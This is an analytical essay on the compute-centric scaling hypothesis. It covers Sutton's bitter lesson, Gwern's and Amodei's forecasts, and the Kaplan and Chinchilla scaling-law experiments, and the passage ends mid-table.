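# The compute-centric scaling hypothesis and forecasts of transformative AI

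## What the compute-centric scaling hypothesis claims

The compute-centric scaling hypothesis holds that artificial intelligence will transform the world mainly because developers apply more computing power and data to methods they already know, or to gradual improvements on those methods. The opposing view is that transformative AI will depend more on ideas that nobody has had yet, such as a learning algorithm closer to the brain's. The difference matters for forecasting because people can measure and extend trends in computing power, but they can't predict the date of a discovery. If the hypothesis is right, a forecaster can estimate when transformative AI will arrive by projecting when the available computing power will reach the amount required.

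The idea is old among neural network researchers. It is closely related to the "bitter lesson" that the computer scientist Rich Sutton drew in 2019, that general methods that draw on computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. The idea became much harder to ignore in May 2020, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) pointed out that GPT-3 was an old design made 117 times larger than its predecessor, yet it could learn new tasks from a few examples, an ability nobody had built into it.

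### Terms

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. FLOP here is always a count, though similar abbreviations often stand for a speed. Gwern gives GPT-3's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is what a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would do in 3,640 days, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

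In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text. Training reduces the loss, which measures the model's prediction error. Gwern gives rough figures in bits per character. Random guessing scores 8, a model that has learned letter frequencies scores about 5, and one that can more or less spell scores 3 or 4. At about 2, the sentences begin to make sense. He estimates that people score around 0.7. When researchers plot loss against compute, the points tend to fall on a smooth curve, and a formula for such a curve is called a scaling law.

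After pre-training, developers usually add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted further based on its scores. Using the finished model takes inference compute, and a lot of it if the model reasons at length before answering.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress since some reference year. Forecasters measure these gains by how much less compute newer methods need to reach an old level of performance, so a method that needs a tenth of the FLOP counts as a factor of ten. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, estimates that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an OOM a year, so effective compute grows by about one OOM a year. Suppose the largest training run today uses 10²⁵ FLOP. At those rates, the largest run in four years would use 10²⁷ FLOP with methods a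 hundred times as efficient as today's, so its effective compute would be 10²⁹ FLOP. Suppose also that the training requirement, the effective compute that would be enough for transformative AI, is 10³⁰ FLOP. Developers would reach it in five years, or in ten without algorithmic progress.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. AGI might not be transformative if it cost more to run than the people it would replace.

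### From falling error to a date

The weak version of the scaling hypothesis is only that loss falls predictably as training compute grows. The strong version adds that new abilities, eventually including general ones, appear as loss falls. The compute-centric version adds that some amount of effective compute is enough for transformative AI, and that it will arrive roughly when developers can obtain that amount.

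Gwern's essay is the best-known statement of the strong version. He defends the view that "intelligence is 'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences", at a scale nobody had then reached. (He uses "weak scaling hypothesis" for something else, the belief he attributed to DeepMind that researchers must still invent the algorithms for intelligence piece by piece, each of which then scales.) He argues that a model learns the easy regularities first. Once it can spell and form sentences, the remaining error lies in the hard cases, such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak. These cases have little effect on the average loss. Getting every pronoun right would lower it by less than 0.02 bits per character, so the last small reductions may account for most of what people would call understanding. Gwern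 also admits that the argument did not always convince him. It shows that a model with low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but not that such a model would be feasible to build. The necessary text might not exist, or the network might have to be absurdly large.

In a note to the essay, Gwern turned this into a date. Gwern guessed that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a human at predicting text, extended the scaling curve to half of GPT-3's loss, and found that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the compute in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, developers would have that much in 2027. If they instead had to wait for costs to fall, halving every 16 months, the compute would cost about $1 billion in 2038. The date therefore depends on how much developers are willing to spend. The compute requirement is also very uncertain, because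 raising the target loss by ten percent in the same formula cuts it about sevenfold. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible, but every compute-centric forecast has the same basic form.

### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, dates his own version of the hypothesis to 2017. In Patel's 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he said that while working on speech recognition at Baidu, he saw consistent gains as he added layers, data and training time to a network. He then saw the same pattern in the video game Dota and in robotics. He described the idea in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis".

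The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about it again in February 2026, and Patel's later interview, *Dario Amodei*, has Amodei's fullest account of the document. Its thesis was that clever techniques matter very little and a few other things matter a lot. He thought he had listed seven:

- raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can go on scaling, such as next-word prediction or reaching a goal in RL
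- two conditions, normalization and conditioning, that keep the calculation numerically stable

Despite the hypothesis's name, compute is only one of the seven items, and developers had to work to satisfy some of the others. Amodei gives the example of broad training data. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow set of fiction, and it did not generalize well to other kinds of text. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and that model did generalize. In a 2024 conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei compared network size, data and training time to the reagents in a chemical reaction, which stops when any one of them runs out.

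In 2026 Amodei said that he still held the same hypothesis and that RL now scaled as pre-training had, with performance on mathematics contests and many other tasks rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time. He thought that these two stages of training, plus models' ability to learn from material in their context, "may just be enough" for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He put the probability of reaching that within ten years at 90 percent, and had a hunch, closer to fifty-fifty, that it would take one to three years. His remaining technical doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. His account is a recollection and a forecast, and his company sells the products of scaling. The general claim that RL scales this smoothly also rests partly on results he reported from inside that company.

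### Three meanings of "mainly"

"AI progress is mainly a matter of scaling" can be a claim about the past, the present or the future.

As a claim about the past, the hypothesis is that compute explains most of the progress so far. The evidence for this is how much compute grew, how much performance improved, and how much of that improvement better methods would have produced without more compute. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the compute in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year, mainly because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. This growth alone doesn't show how much of the progress came from compute, since data and methods improved over the same years.

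As a claim about the present, the hypothesis means that compute is the binding constraint, so developers would gain more from extra compute than from extra amounts of anything else. The relevant evidence is how much more a laboratory could do with twice the chips than with twice the researchers or twice the data. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a 2026 memo that OpenAI sent its investors under the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". The memo is weak evidence, because a company that has bet on owning more chips than its rivals would write that whether or not it was true. The underlying constraint may also be the revenue to pay for chips. Amodei told Patel that if he bought $1 trillion of compute a year for 2027 and revenue came in at $800 billion, Anthropic would go bankrupt.

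Gwern denied in 2020 that compute was the constraint. He thought hardware was plentiful but laboratories lacked the conviction to use it. A firm believer in scaling can therefore think that something other than compute is limiting progress.

As a claim about the future, the hypothesis means that compute and data will suffice without new ideas. This is the hardest of the three claims to support because it concerns capabilities that no system has yet shown. The evidence consists of extrapolations and arguments about what present methods can and cannot learn. Patel raised an objection with Amodei, which Patel associated with Sutton, that a system with the core of human learning would not need special practice environments for spreadsheets and web browsers. Amodei partly agreed. He called it a genuine puzzle that models need trillions of words and people do not, but guessed that this probably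 does not matter.

The claim about the past does not entail the claim about the future. Even if compute accounts for nine tenths of the progress since 2012, the remaining tenth could include an invention without which much of the compute would have been wasted, and further progress could require another such invention. Compute's share of past progress is also an average over the problems that existing methods could solve, so it is weak evidence about the others. The claim about the present does not entail the claim about the future either, since compute could be the bottleneck this year and stop being the bottleneck once existing methods reach their limits.

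### Algorithmic progress as a multiplier

Hardly anyone claims that more compute would be sufficient without any improvement in methods. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe the scaling hypothesis as the expectation that scale will remain a primary determinant of what models can do, and that scaling "existing and foreseeable AI techniques" will produce many abilities that current systems lack. "Foreseeable" techniques include ones not yet developed, and the compute-centric version accounts for these by treating better methods as a multiplier on compute. The same adjustment is useful in regulation. Anderljung and colleagues consider a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, observe that models below a fixed threshold would grow more capable each year as methods improve, and suggest a formula that lowers the threshold over time.

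The multiplier is valid as long as a new method does with less compute what the old one could have done with more. Even believers in scaling disagree about whether real inventions work this way. Gwern thought the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, was mostly about efficiency, and that the older recurrent networks would probably have worked too. Amodei, talking to Patel in 2023, expected a recurrent network to improve along a different slope, and thought some things would be very hard for it to represent because it cannot look far back in a text. If the slopes differ, the multiplier changes with scale. If the old method levels off short of the target, no amount of extra compute would have been enough, and the term "effective compute" no longer has a meaning.

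The hypothesis also risks fitting any outcome. Its proponents can attribute an early arrival of transformative AI to fast algorithmic progress and a late one to a high compute requirement. If it comes through an unexpected invention, they can describe the invention afterwards as three orders of magnitude of effective compute. Besides compute and algorithmic efficiency, Aschenbrenner counts the gains from "unhobbling", or turning a chatbot into an agent, which are even less clearly defined. Amodei told Fridman that whenever critics had predicted an obstacle, either more scale had removed it or developers had found a way around it, but a way around it may well be a new idea rather than a result of scale.

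Reinforcement learning (RL) is a good test of how much the hypothesis can accommodate. In 2023 Amodei said developers would have to turn to RL if next-word prediction failed, and he expected this to slow them down because someone has to design the reward. By 2026 RL was a second stage after pre-training, which he said was still producing gains. He counted RL's success as evidence for the hypothesis, whose list of conditions, as he remembers it, had always included RL objectives. A skeptic could just as reasonably say that the hypothesis had been amended to include RL.

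### Whether the hypothesis can fail

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that only the weak version of the hypothesis is falsifiable. Under the weak version, loss follows a power law as compute grows, so this version would be false if loss flattened out while compute kept growing. They also find it uninteresting, since nobody would care about the power law if it had no connection with what models can do.

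The strong version makes that connection by adding a premise, called the compression hypothesis, that a model which predicts unseen data well must have learned a compact simulation of whatever produced the data. From this, researchers infer that new abilities will appear as loss falls, and they typically describe these abilities as sharp and unpredictable. The unpredictability makes the strong version hard to refute. If nobody has named an ability beforehand, a proponent can always respond to its absence at one model size by pointing to the next size up. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin conclude that the strong version is not falsifiable "in its current guise".

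One measurement problem is that a skill can seem to appear suddenly because of how it is graded. For example, arithmetic may seem to jump when only exact answers count, but improve smoothly when the grader counts how many symbols are wrong. Anderljung and colleagues reply, fairly I think, that exact answers are often what matters, and that nobody knows in advance which smooth measure will track accuracy on exact answers.

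The other problem is that language models' scores on different intelligence tests don't correlate the way people's do. That correlation is the reason for thinking that the tests measure one underlying ability, so without it, an IQ of 150 for GPT-4 means almost nothing.

Proponents concede much of this. Gwern asked in his essay whether anyone had predicted, quantitatively, that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, and answered "Not that I know of." By December 2020 he had found almost no researcher willing to predict publicly what models of one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters could do. Amodei said in 2023 that loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures but specific abilities are very hard to predict, just as one can forecast average weather but not the weather on a particular day.

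A proponent can hold the strong version without the claim of unpredictability and name a threshold in advance. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin include unpredictability in their definition because researchers talked that way, but they also recommend exact predictions, registered before the experiment, on a varied set of measures. For the compute-centric version, a proponent would have to state which methods count as existing or foreseeable, how much effective compute is enough, and which tasks a system trained with that much will do and at what success rate. The multiplier has to be measured separately, by checking how much less compute new methods need to match an old result, because otherwise the forecaster can adjust it afterwards to fit. If a system trained with at least the stated amount cannot do the tasks, that version is false. Gwern's calculation comes close to this form. It puts the requirement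 at about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and he argues that a model that reached human-level loss should be able to replace people in any text-writing job.

The choice of task then matters a great deal. In 2023 Amodei predicted that within three years someone could talk to an AI system for an hour and hardly be able to tell it from a generally well-educated person. In 2026 Patel agreed that Amodei had been right. But Patel had assumed that such a system would also automate large parts of white-collar work, and it had not.

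Few forecasters name a single compute threshold for transformative AI as a whole. The models of Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson spread their probability over many orders of magnitude of possible training requirements, which fairly reflects how little anyone knows. But if one level of compute fails to produce transformative AI, that rules out only the bottom of the range, so a forecast with a wide enough range can take a long time to disprove.

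## The historical cases behind Sutton's bitter lesson

Much of the historical argument for the compute-centric hypothesis goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short blog post by Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton claimed that across seventy years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation had proved the most effective "by a large margin". He attributed this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers usually plan a project as if the available compute were fixed, in which case building in human expertise would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more compute becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't.

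Sutton granted that expertise and computation need not conflict, but argued that in practice they do, because working on one leaves less time for the other, and because built-in knowledge complicates a program and makes it harder to scale. He described a recurring pattern. Researchers build in what they know, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who took the opposite approach and scaled up search (trying out very many possibilities) or learning (adjusting the program from data or experience). He thought these two methods could keep making use of more compute indefinitely.

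### The four cases

Before 1997, most computer chess researchers worked on programs that drew on human understanding of the game. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov that year, relied instead on deep search, using special hardware that examined 200 million positions a second. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected the records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, about half the gap between a master and a grandmaster. Differences in compute accounted for 88 percent of the variation in playing strength.

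That figure probably overstates compute's contribution. Chess programmers found better methods during the same decades that their machines got faster, and a calculation that attributes only the remainder to algorithms counts any improvement in method that kept pace with compute as an effect of compute. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single desktop computer from 1994. Better software could therefore have reached that level with a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's compute, but nobody in 1994 knew how to write it, and having enough compute let IBM succeed without it.

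Go followed about twenty years later. After each player has moved once, there are 400 possible positions in chess and more than 130,000 in Go, so researchers worked hard to avoid search by using human knowledge and special features of the game. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol, combined search with a value function, which estimates who is winning and improves as the program plays against itself. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue. They found a gain of 246 Elo points in Go for each tenfold increase in compute, almost the same as in chess. Sutton has since described AlphaGo as in some sense a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, an earlier backgammon program, though he added that AlphaGo's designers also found a new way to search.

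In the 1970s, DARPA, the American defense research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which use statistics to estimate the most probable sequence of sounds in a recording. The systems using these models needed much more computation, and they won. Deep learning later replaced them, with even less built-in knowledge, more compute and very large training sets. Sutton doesn't quantify how much of the progress came from compute, and because the training sets grew too, the case is evidence that compute and data together improved speech recognition.

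Early vision programs searched an image for edges, simple solid shapes, or features picked out by a hand-designed formula called SIFT. Neural networks that learn their own features later replaced these programs. Sutton gives no figure here either, but the history in *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) suggests that compute mattered a great deal. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, by 1963, and had combined it with image-processing networks by 1989. But the networks needed many layers to work well, and researchers couldn't train networks that deep until they repurposed graphics chips (GPUs) in the 2000s. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-labeling test, then jumped in 2011, 2012 and 2015 as the networks got deeper.

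### From the lesson to the hypothesis

Sutton's essay contains no estimate of the compute needed to train transformative AI and no date for its arrival. A forecast based on the essay needs at least three additional assumptions.

One is that training language models is a general method of the kind Sutton had in mind. He wrote about search and learning as broad classes, and said little about how much work it takes to find a version of either that scales. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) traces the popular slogan "Scale Is All You Need" to the essay, but the slogan is a stronger claim than Sutton made. Even if methods that use compute tend to win, any particular method may not keep winning.

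Another assumption is that the pattern extends to general intelligence. Each of Sutton's winning systems did only one job, and a general method doesn't necessarily produce a general system. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's point that MuZero, a later DeepMind system that learned to play games, was a general method for training specialists that each played one game. Sutton replied that the idea was completely general and that its designers had never set out to build one agent for every game. That may be so, but then MuZero isn't evidence of what would have happened if they had tried. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the bitter lesson but still favors specialized systems. On this view, building a program that predicts protein folding will require less and less human knowledge of proteins, but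 the program will still do better if it concentrates on them.

The four cases also had unusually clear measures of success. A 2019 reply to Sutton, quoted in the newsletter Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, pointed out that in vision and speech recognition the metric matches the goal, whereas nobody has such a metric for "solving intelligence". *Epistemic Compression* (2026) adds that the lesson holds where data are plentiful and conditions are stable, and that simple methods with built-in knowledge do better where conditions shift. The chess and Go cases can't test this claim because the rules of those games never change.

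The remaining assumption concerns the date and is largely about money. Sutton's explanation depends on compute getting cheaper, but the growth OpenAI measured in the largest training runs came mainly from using and paying for more chips. The same difference accounts for the gap between Gwern's two dates, 2027 and 2038. Thompson and colleagues found that performance in the fields they studied rises by a roughly fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute. If compute stopped getting cheaper, each equal gain would cost ten times as much as the one before. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) argues that Moore's law had stopped working a decade earlier, and that nobody will be able to afford better models if scaling is the only way to get them.

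Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not apply to the next seventy years.

### Sutton on language models

Many people cite *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build larger language models, but Sutton doubts that these models are a good example of it. He told Patel that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, and that they scale only up to the limits of the internet. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson, with language models on the losing side.

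Sutton's deeper objection is that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. It has no goal beyond that prediction, so in ordinary use it gets no signal about whether its answer was right, and it doesn't change when something unexpected happens. Patel replied that models do catch mistakes in the middle of a math problem and start again. Sutton conceded that a system looking for a proof has a goal, but he regards mathematics as closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves. He also argued that the world is too big for training in advance to cover what a worker learns on the job about particular clients and colleagues.

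Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, are more conciliatory. Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton argue that strong systems will soon have little left to learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science, and that this data by definition doesn't contain new theorems and discoveries. They think agents should instead generate their own data by acting over long periods, with rewards based on measured consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring agent, rather than on a human rater's opinion of each answer. Their main example is AlphaProof, the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning with a proof-checking system. Silver and Sutton believe that today's technology, "with appropriately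 chosen algorithms", is already a powerful enough foundation. This view is close to the compute-centric hypothesis, though a lot depends on how hard it is to choose the algorithms.

Sutton and Silver both now have companies to promote, and their commercial interests are opposite to Amodei's. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which was raising about $1 billion in its first round, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

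Amodei told Patel in 2026 that his own hypothesis was "basically the same" as the bitter lesson. He places pre-training somewhere between evolution and human learning, because a language model starts from random weights, whereas evolution has given a newborn's brain a great deal of structure. On this view, the huge amount of text a model needs is a weaker objection than it seems. Patel defends language models as a good place to start, even though most future compute may well go into learning from experience. A language model gets some answers right from the beginning, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. In a follow-up episode, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilization. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then to build successors along Sutton's lines.

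Sutton answers that starting from human knowledge is harmless in principle but has always gone badly in practice, because researchers get locked into it. This is hard to reconcile with AlphaProof, which started from human proofs and which his own paper presents as a success. It is also hard to reconcile with his 2019 essay, which counts speech recognizers and image networks as victories for learning even though they learned from recordings and pictures that people had collected and labeled. If relying on human data disqualifies language models, it also weakens half of the essay's evidence. His remaining objection is that the supply of human data is limited, and whether that matters depends on how far RL can keep improving a model after the useful text runs out.

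### The choice of cases

Sutton chose his four fields after their results were known, and he mentions no general method that scaled well and then disappointed. Silver and Sutton describe one such method, used in game-playing agents such as AlphaZero. These agents improved with larger networks, more experience and longer thinking time, but the approach did not carry over from simulated games with exact rewards to open-ended real-world problems. Researchers largely dropped it in favor of models trained on human text.

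Built-in knowledge has kept its value in some fields. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on neural force fields, networks that predict the forces between atoms. Networks with the relevant symmetries built in (if you rotate a molecule, the forces rotate with it) kept their advantage as the researchers scaled them up. Sutton had listed symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in.

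Evidence from a wider range of fields supports only part of the lesson. Thompson and colleagues also studied weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and across all five of their fields compute explained between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement. But traditional weather programs run on physical equations that people wrote into them, so more compute can greatly improve results without general methods beating human expertise.

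A better answer is that the lesson did well on a later case, writing text, which was not one of Sutton's four examples. GPT-3 appeared fourteen months after the essay. Sutton told Patel that language had "seemed different" and that the success of neural networks at it surprised him. One success that he didn't select is stronger evidence than several that he did, although he now disputes whether this one counts, which complicates the defense.

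### Human design in the winning systems

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week of Sutton's post, arguing in *A Better Lesson* that the winning systems contain plenty of human ingenuity that Sutton overlooked. For example, people designed image-labeling networks to use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole picture, so the networks don't have to learn separately that a cat can appear on the left or on the right. Brooks thought that learning this from data would take many orders of magnitude more computation. Nobody had built in the human ability to see an object's color as constant under changing light, and one network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph sign. More training images might fix this, but people would have to collect and label them, and Brooks called it "sleight of hand" not to count that work.

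In Sutton's defense, his essay openly mentions convolution. He advised researchers to build in methods for discovering things and leave out the discoveries. Convolution is a borderline case, but it works for cats, tumors and road signs, whereas a hand-written description of a cat is useful only for cats. People did have to supply less subject knowledge in all four fields, even if the total amount of human work did not fall.

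Brooks is still right that a graph of compute leaves out this work. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Ilya Sutskever, whose 2012 image network AlexNet did much to popularize deep learning, calls the years from 2012 to 2020 the "age of research" and only those from 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling". AlphaGo belongs to the first period. The work has since shifted to building environments where models practice skills. Patel pointed out to Amodei that whole companies now seem to exist to teach models to use particular software, such as Slack. Amodei wouldn't speak for other developers, but said Anthropic wants its models to generalize from these environments, as they did from broad text, rather than to teach them every possible skill. If the models do generalize this way, each skill should take less human work as they improve. Otherwise,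 forecasters who rely on compute also have to account for who will build all the environments.

Brooks also argued that ever larger networks were impractical, because progress in chips was slowing and a self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. So far developers have paid for larger networks anyway. Hooker cites an estimate of more than $12 million for training GPT-3, and six years later Amodei was discussing whether to buy $1 trillion of compute a year.

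### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades. Ordinary processors (CPUs) pass data to and from memory through a single channel, which makes them bad at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks require. The popular programming languages in AI, LISP and Prolog, suited hand-written logical rules. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

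This matters for Sutton's argument because the methods that scaled may just have been the ones that suited the chips of the day. Hooker's modern example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and other chips optimized for matrix multiplication. Designing a new generation of chips costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years, so few people will do it for an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about the transformer, whose dominance encourages chipmakers to optimize for it and may shut out designs that would do better in the long run.

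*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) offers the partial answer that researchers can also influence hardware, by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available and so creating a market for them. More importantly, Hooker's history is in one way good evidence for the compute-centric view, because neural networks were a known method that mostly lacked suitable compute, and they succeeded once they had it.

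In 1990 a forecaster could have extended the trend in computing power correctly and still not have known that neural networks were the method to bet on, or that chips made for video games would make them practical. Another method could be lacking suitable hardware today. If transformers are enough to reach transformative AI, that won't much affect when it arrives. If they level off first, the date will depend on when somebody builds the right hardware for their successor, which can't be predicted from the trend in FLOP.

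## Pre-training experiments that measure loss against compute and data

Scaling experiments give cleaner evidence than Sutton's historical cases because researchers keep the method as constant as they can, vary the size of the model and the amount of text, and record the loss. Compute-centric forecasts, including Gwern's, extend the resulting curves.

### How a scaling experiment works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives the usual estimate of training compute:

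C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Researchers train models of many sizes with the same compute budget, so the larger models train on less text. The smallest models lack the capacity to learn all they could from their text, and the largest use up the budget early in their training. Loss is therefore lowest at an intermediate size, which is the best size for that budget. The researchers repeat this at several budgets, fit a curve through the best models, and extend it to budgets they haven't tried. The curve predicts how low the loss will go and how to divide the compute between a bigger model and more text.

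### Kaplan's laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss followed a power law in whichever resource was scarce. It fell in proportion to N^−0.076 when only the number of parameters (N) limited it, to D^−0.095 when only the amount of data (D) did, and to C^−0.050 when compute (C) was limited and they allocated it optimally. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent, and using ten times the compute cut it by about 11 percent. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude.

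The ratio of the network's width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with little effect on the loss, as long as the number of parameters stayed the same. This is some of the best early evidence for the compute-centric view, since it suggests that a design choice researchers used to worry about mattered much less than scale.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73, and the amount of data only as C^0.27. Given ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and use about twice as much text. Developers followed this advice, training both GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens.

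The same calculations showed that the laws had to fail somewhere. If data grows that slowly, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that amount of text. The two laws begin to conflict at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, though this estimate could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction. Kaplan and colleagues described this point as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced four months later, used more than a third of that compute.

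### Chinchilla

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) came to a different conclusion about how to split compute between model size and data. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways. First, they followed the training curves of models of fixed size and noted which had the lowest loss at each compute budget. Second, they trained models of different sizes on each of nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and found the size with the lowest final loss. Third, they fitted a formula to all the final losses. The best model size grew with compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 under the three methods, so parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. In practice this came to about 20 tokens per parameter.

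Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction with a model called Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, over four times its data (1.4 trillion tokens) and the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 percent, and did better in 51 of the subjects. It used nearly 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the valley experiment, so this tested the prediction outside the range of that experiment. The comparison with Gopher wasn't perfectly clean, because Chinchilla was also trained with a better optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters). But in a smaller test at 10²¹ FLOP, where they kept the setups as similar as possible, the model size they recommended also beat the size based on Kaplan's law.

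The new exponent greatly increases the amount of text a very large training run would need. For Gwern's requirement of about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, Kaplan's law calls for roughly 10 trillion tokens, whereas 20 tokens per parameter implies about 76 trillion parameters and 1.5 quadrillion tokens. That makes the supply of text, a minor concern under Kaplan's law, a possible limit on training.

### Why the two studies disagreed

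Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and the Kaplan team's to the Kaplan team's use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, showed that this was mostly wrong. They reproduced the Kaplan result and then corrected its setup one step at a time, over more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed like this:

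| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the Kaplan setup | 0.835 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of the run | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 |

The Kaplan team measured 0.88 before adjusting it to 0.73 for batch size, the amount of text in each training step. The unadjusted 0.88 is the figure to compare with 0.835. The last layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for little of a large model's compute, but leaving it out missed roughly 90 percent of the compute in the smallest models. The long warmup also distorted the results for small models, which had to train on more text than they should have needed just to get past it.

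Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, started from the Chinchilla formula and used it to generate artificial training curves for models in the Kaplan size range. Like the Kaplan team, they left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary and the positions of words, and the exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78. When they trained five tiny models, they got 0.49 if they counted every parameter and 0.74 if they used Kaplan's count.

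The Chinchilla exponent has held up well. For two years, however, developers used a lot of compute to train oversized models, partly because of how one team had counted parameters in very small models.

### The loss formula, with numbers

The third Chinchilla method fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). N and D are again parameters and training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the data. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

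The table below applies these constants to Chinchilla and to a run with 100 times the compute, where the model and the dataset are each ten times larger.

| | Chinchilla | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 700 billion |
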